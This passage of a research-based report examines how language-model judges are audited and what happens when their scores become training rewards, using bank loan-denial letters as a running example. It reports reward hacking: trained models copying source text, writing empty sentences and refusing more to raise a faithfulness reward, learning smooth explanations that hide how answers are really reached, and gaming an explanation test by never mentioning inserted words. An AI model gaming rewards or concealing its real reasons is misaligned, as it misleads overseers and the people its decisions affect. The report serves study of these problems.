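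The improvement is large, but the 49% needs qualification. Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were malformed or truncated responses, which are relatively easy to recognise. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, and 13 (22%) were right. The team also tuned the judges on the benchmark it used to report the results. It audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules, but the later ones entirely by hand.

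The perfect score on severe failures is limited evidence, because Rohlfs and colleagues built that set by dropping every case on which people and language-model judges disagreed. It therefore contains only failures that judges could already recognise. Some evaluators had as few as 12 cases, for which the 95% interval goes down to 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the set doesn't measure how many moderate or borderline failures the judges miss. The evaluator for ungrounded claims, the closest of the 21 to faithfulness, went from flagging 4.15% of the benchmark to flagging nothing. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so it may have missed some real faults.

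For three evaluators, the team kept the rubric fixed and required three failing runs instead of one, which cut flags by only about 40%. If errors had been independent between runs, a false-positive rate of 1% would have fallen to one in a million, so a judge evidently often repeats its mistakes on the same text. In the bank's case, a 40% cut would raise precision only from 8% to 13%. Going by the team's records, the rubric changes seem to have produced most of the improvement, though the team didn't test the three changes separately.

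### Softer rules can excuse a false sentence

MagicSchool's old rubric for excessive praise failed a response that contained three praise phrases. The new one fails a response only if it contains at least five and the praise displaces the educational content. This makes sense for praise, which is a matter of degree.

It would work badly for the loan letters. Only one of the five sentences in Bank B's letter is false, so a rule that the fault must dominate the letter would pass it. Requiring all five runs to agree could also pass it. If each run has an independent 90% chance of marking the postcode sentence as refuted, all five will do so only 59% of the time. The bank would do better to keep the strict rule for false claims and require the judge to quote the log.

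Softening also makes sense only if the judge flags too much, as faithfulness metrics can. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, the faithfulness metric from the RAGAS toolkit gave a less than perfect score to all 20 answers tested, including five that the author considered free of unsupported claims. No cut-off separated those five from the rest. But Arunkumar's judges flagged too little, passing nearly every explanation of a denied request when asked whether its reasons were correct. The judges in C²-Faith also scored solutions with missing steps too highly. Requiring several failing verdicts would make judges like these miss even more errors.

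### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published guidance on checking language-model judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends scoring the same output several times, since large swings suggest the rubric is ambiguous. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using statistics that correct for chance, such as kappa, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most items are sound. Google also suggests giving each criterion its own judge and running at least two different models on the same output.

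MagicSchool could have quickly learned by comparing two models that its factual-accuracy problem came from the upgrade. Running the judge repeatedly is a weaker check because a judge can be consistently wrong, and many of MagicSchool's repeated flags were wrong. A bank could follow all of Google's advice and still not know whether its judge can detect the false postcode sentence if its raters read only the letters.

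### When the score becomes a reward

A judge's mistakes waste an analyst's time in a product, but can change the model itself if the scores are used in training. Reinforcement learning typically has a model write several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that G-Eval may favour text written by language models, so using its scores as a reward could reinforce a model's existing habits.

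Later work shows that a reward can go wrong even if the scorer has no such preference. Pham, Vu and colleagues trained models to answer questions from supplied passages in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026). The reward was the share of sentences in an answer that a small checking model classified as supported by the passages. This reward measures faithfulness to the source, and a sentence copied from the passages almost always passes.

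If *s*_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, *s*_a the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

*R* = *s*_a + *ρ*(*s*_c − *s*_a)

On one set of answers, people marked 12.2% of the models' own sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones as unsupported. At those rates, an answer with no copied sentences would have an expected reward of 87.8%, and a fully copied one 98.1%. A model can therefore raise its reward by copying, without getting better at writing supported sentences.

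That is what happened when Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the base model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
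| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

A sentence is "empty" if the checker would accept it based on the question alone, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Both penalties reduced copying compared with the reward alone, but the model then wrote emptier answers and refused more often.

A more careful reward can help. Pham and colleagues' method rewards only supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that add information beyond the question. It also compares each sentence with other sentences, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. In the median case, this cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. But two language-model judges rated the answers about equal to the base model's overall.

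### Which judges make usable rewards

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its effect as a training reward. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that citation judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in false-positive and false-negative rates, and warns that training would reinforce a judge's bias toward either error. A model may learn to make fewer claims if the judge is harsh, or learn which unsupported claims the judge accepts if it is lenient. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), doubts shared by several judges led the trained model to refuse, even when a jury of judges set the reward.

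A reward also has to vary between answers. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) used four checkers to train models to answer medical questions, and found that whether a checker gave a usable signal depended on the spread of its outputs during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data. Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, so if every answer gets the same score, the model has nothing to learn from. MagicSchool's median evaluator now flags only 0.04% of the benchmark, which suits analysts with limited time but would make the evaluator nearly useless as a reward.

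### Training explanations to satisfy a judge

Each of these shortcuts has a counterpart in the loan letters, although neither MagicSchool's judges nor the copying experiments dealt with explanations of a model's decisions. A model rewarded for faithfulness to the application could copy the applicant's income from the form without saying whether it affected the decision. It could also write more sentences like "Standard steps were followed", or decline to give reasons.

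Pham and colleagues' remedy is harder to apply to the banks' letters. They could improve their reward because the passages contain the evidence for each sentence. A judge without the engineers' log gives the postcode sentence the same reward at both banks, whether it is true or false. If the judge gives reassuring letters higher scores, training will make the false denial more common at Bank B. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this faithfulness bias and describes one attempt to fix it by also giving the reward model information about the internal states of the model being explained.

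Some researchers already use faithfulness judgments of reasoning traces to train models. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a judge checks whether a trace follows its plan, matches its citations, supports its answer and stays within the retrieved documents. The average of these checks is part of the reward. The paper defines faithfulness as consistency and support within the text, and doesn't claim that the trace reveals the model's hidden computation. The same judge also produces the paper's main faithfulness results, so improvement in those results partly measures how well the model has learned to satisfy that judge. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots, using a specially trained critic to label five links in each trace as consistent or inconsistent.

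Such training could remove real contradictions, but it could also remove the visible signs of unfaithfulness that a text-only judge relies on. If a model learns to write smooth traces but still reaches its answers in some other way, the judge's scores will rise even though they have become weaker evidence of faithfulness.

### Rewarding explanations that pass a test

A developer can avoid this problem by basing the reward on the model's behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* rewards explanations for mentioning a factor if and only if it influences the decision. The researchers test for influence by inserting words into questions. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wants credit, the explanation has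 to mention the secrecy to earn the reward.

A model can exploit this rule too, by never mentioning any of the inserted words. If only one word in ten changes the answer, the model will be right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore also measure the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, which is zero for that strategy. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a type of question that the models hadn't trained on. A separate experiment taught models to predict which words would change their answers, but their explanations still didn't mention those words.

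The improvement carried over poorly to another kind of change. Training Llama 3.1 8B on inserted words made it slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training it on opinions didn't help with inserted words. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, found a similar limit for reasoning traces. They trained three models to score better on one test at a time, such as whether the answer changes when someone adds a mistake to the trace, then measured scores on the other tests. Among the tests that alter the trace, training on one improved scores on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on a test that makes the model forget a reasoning step was more reliable and improved scores on the other tests in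 47 of 55 comparisons. They left out planted hints because the results depend so much on the classifier, as Young found.

A bank that trained its model to disclose the postcode's influence should therefore check the letters by changing entries it didn't use in training.
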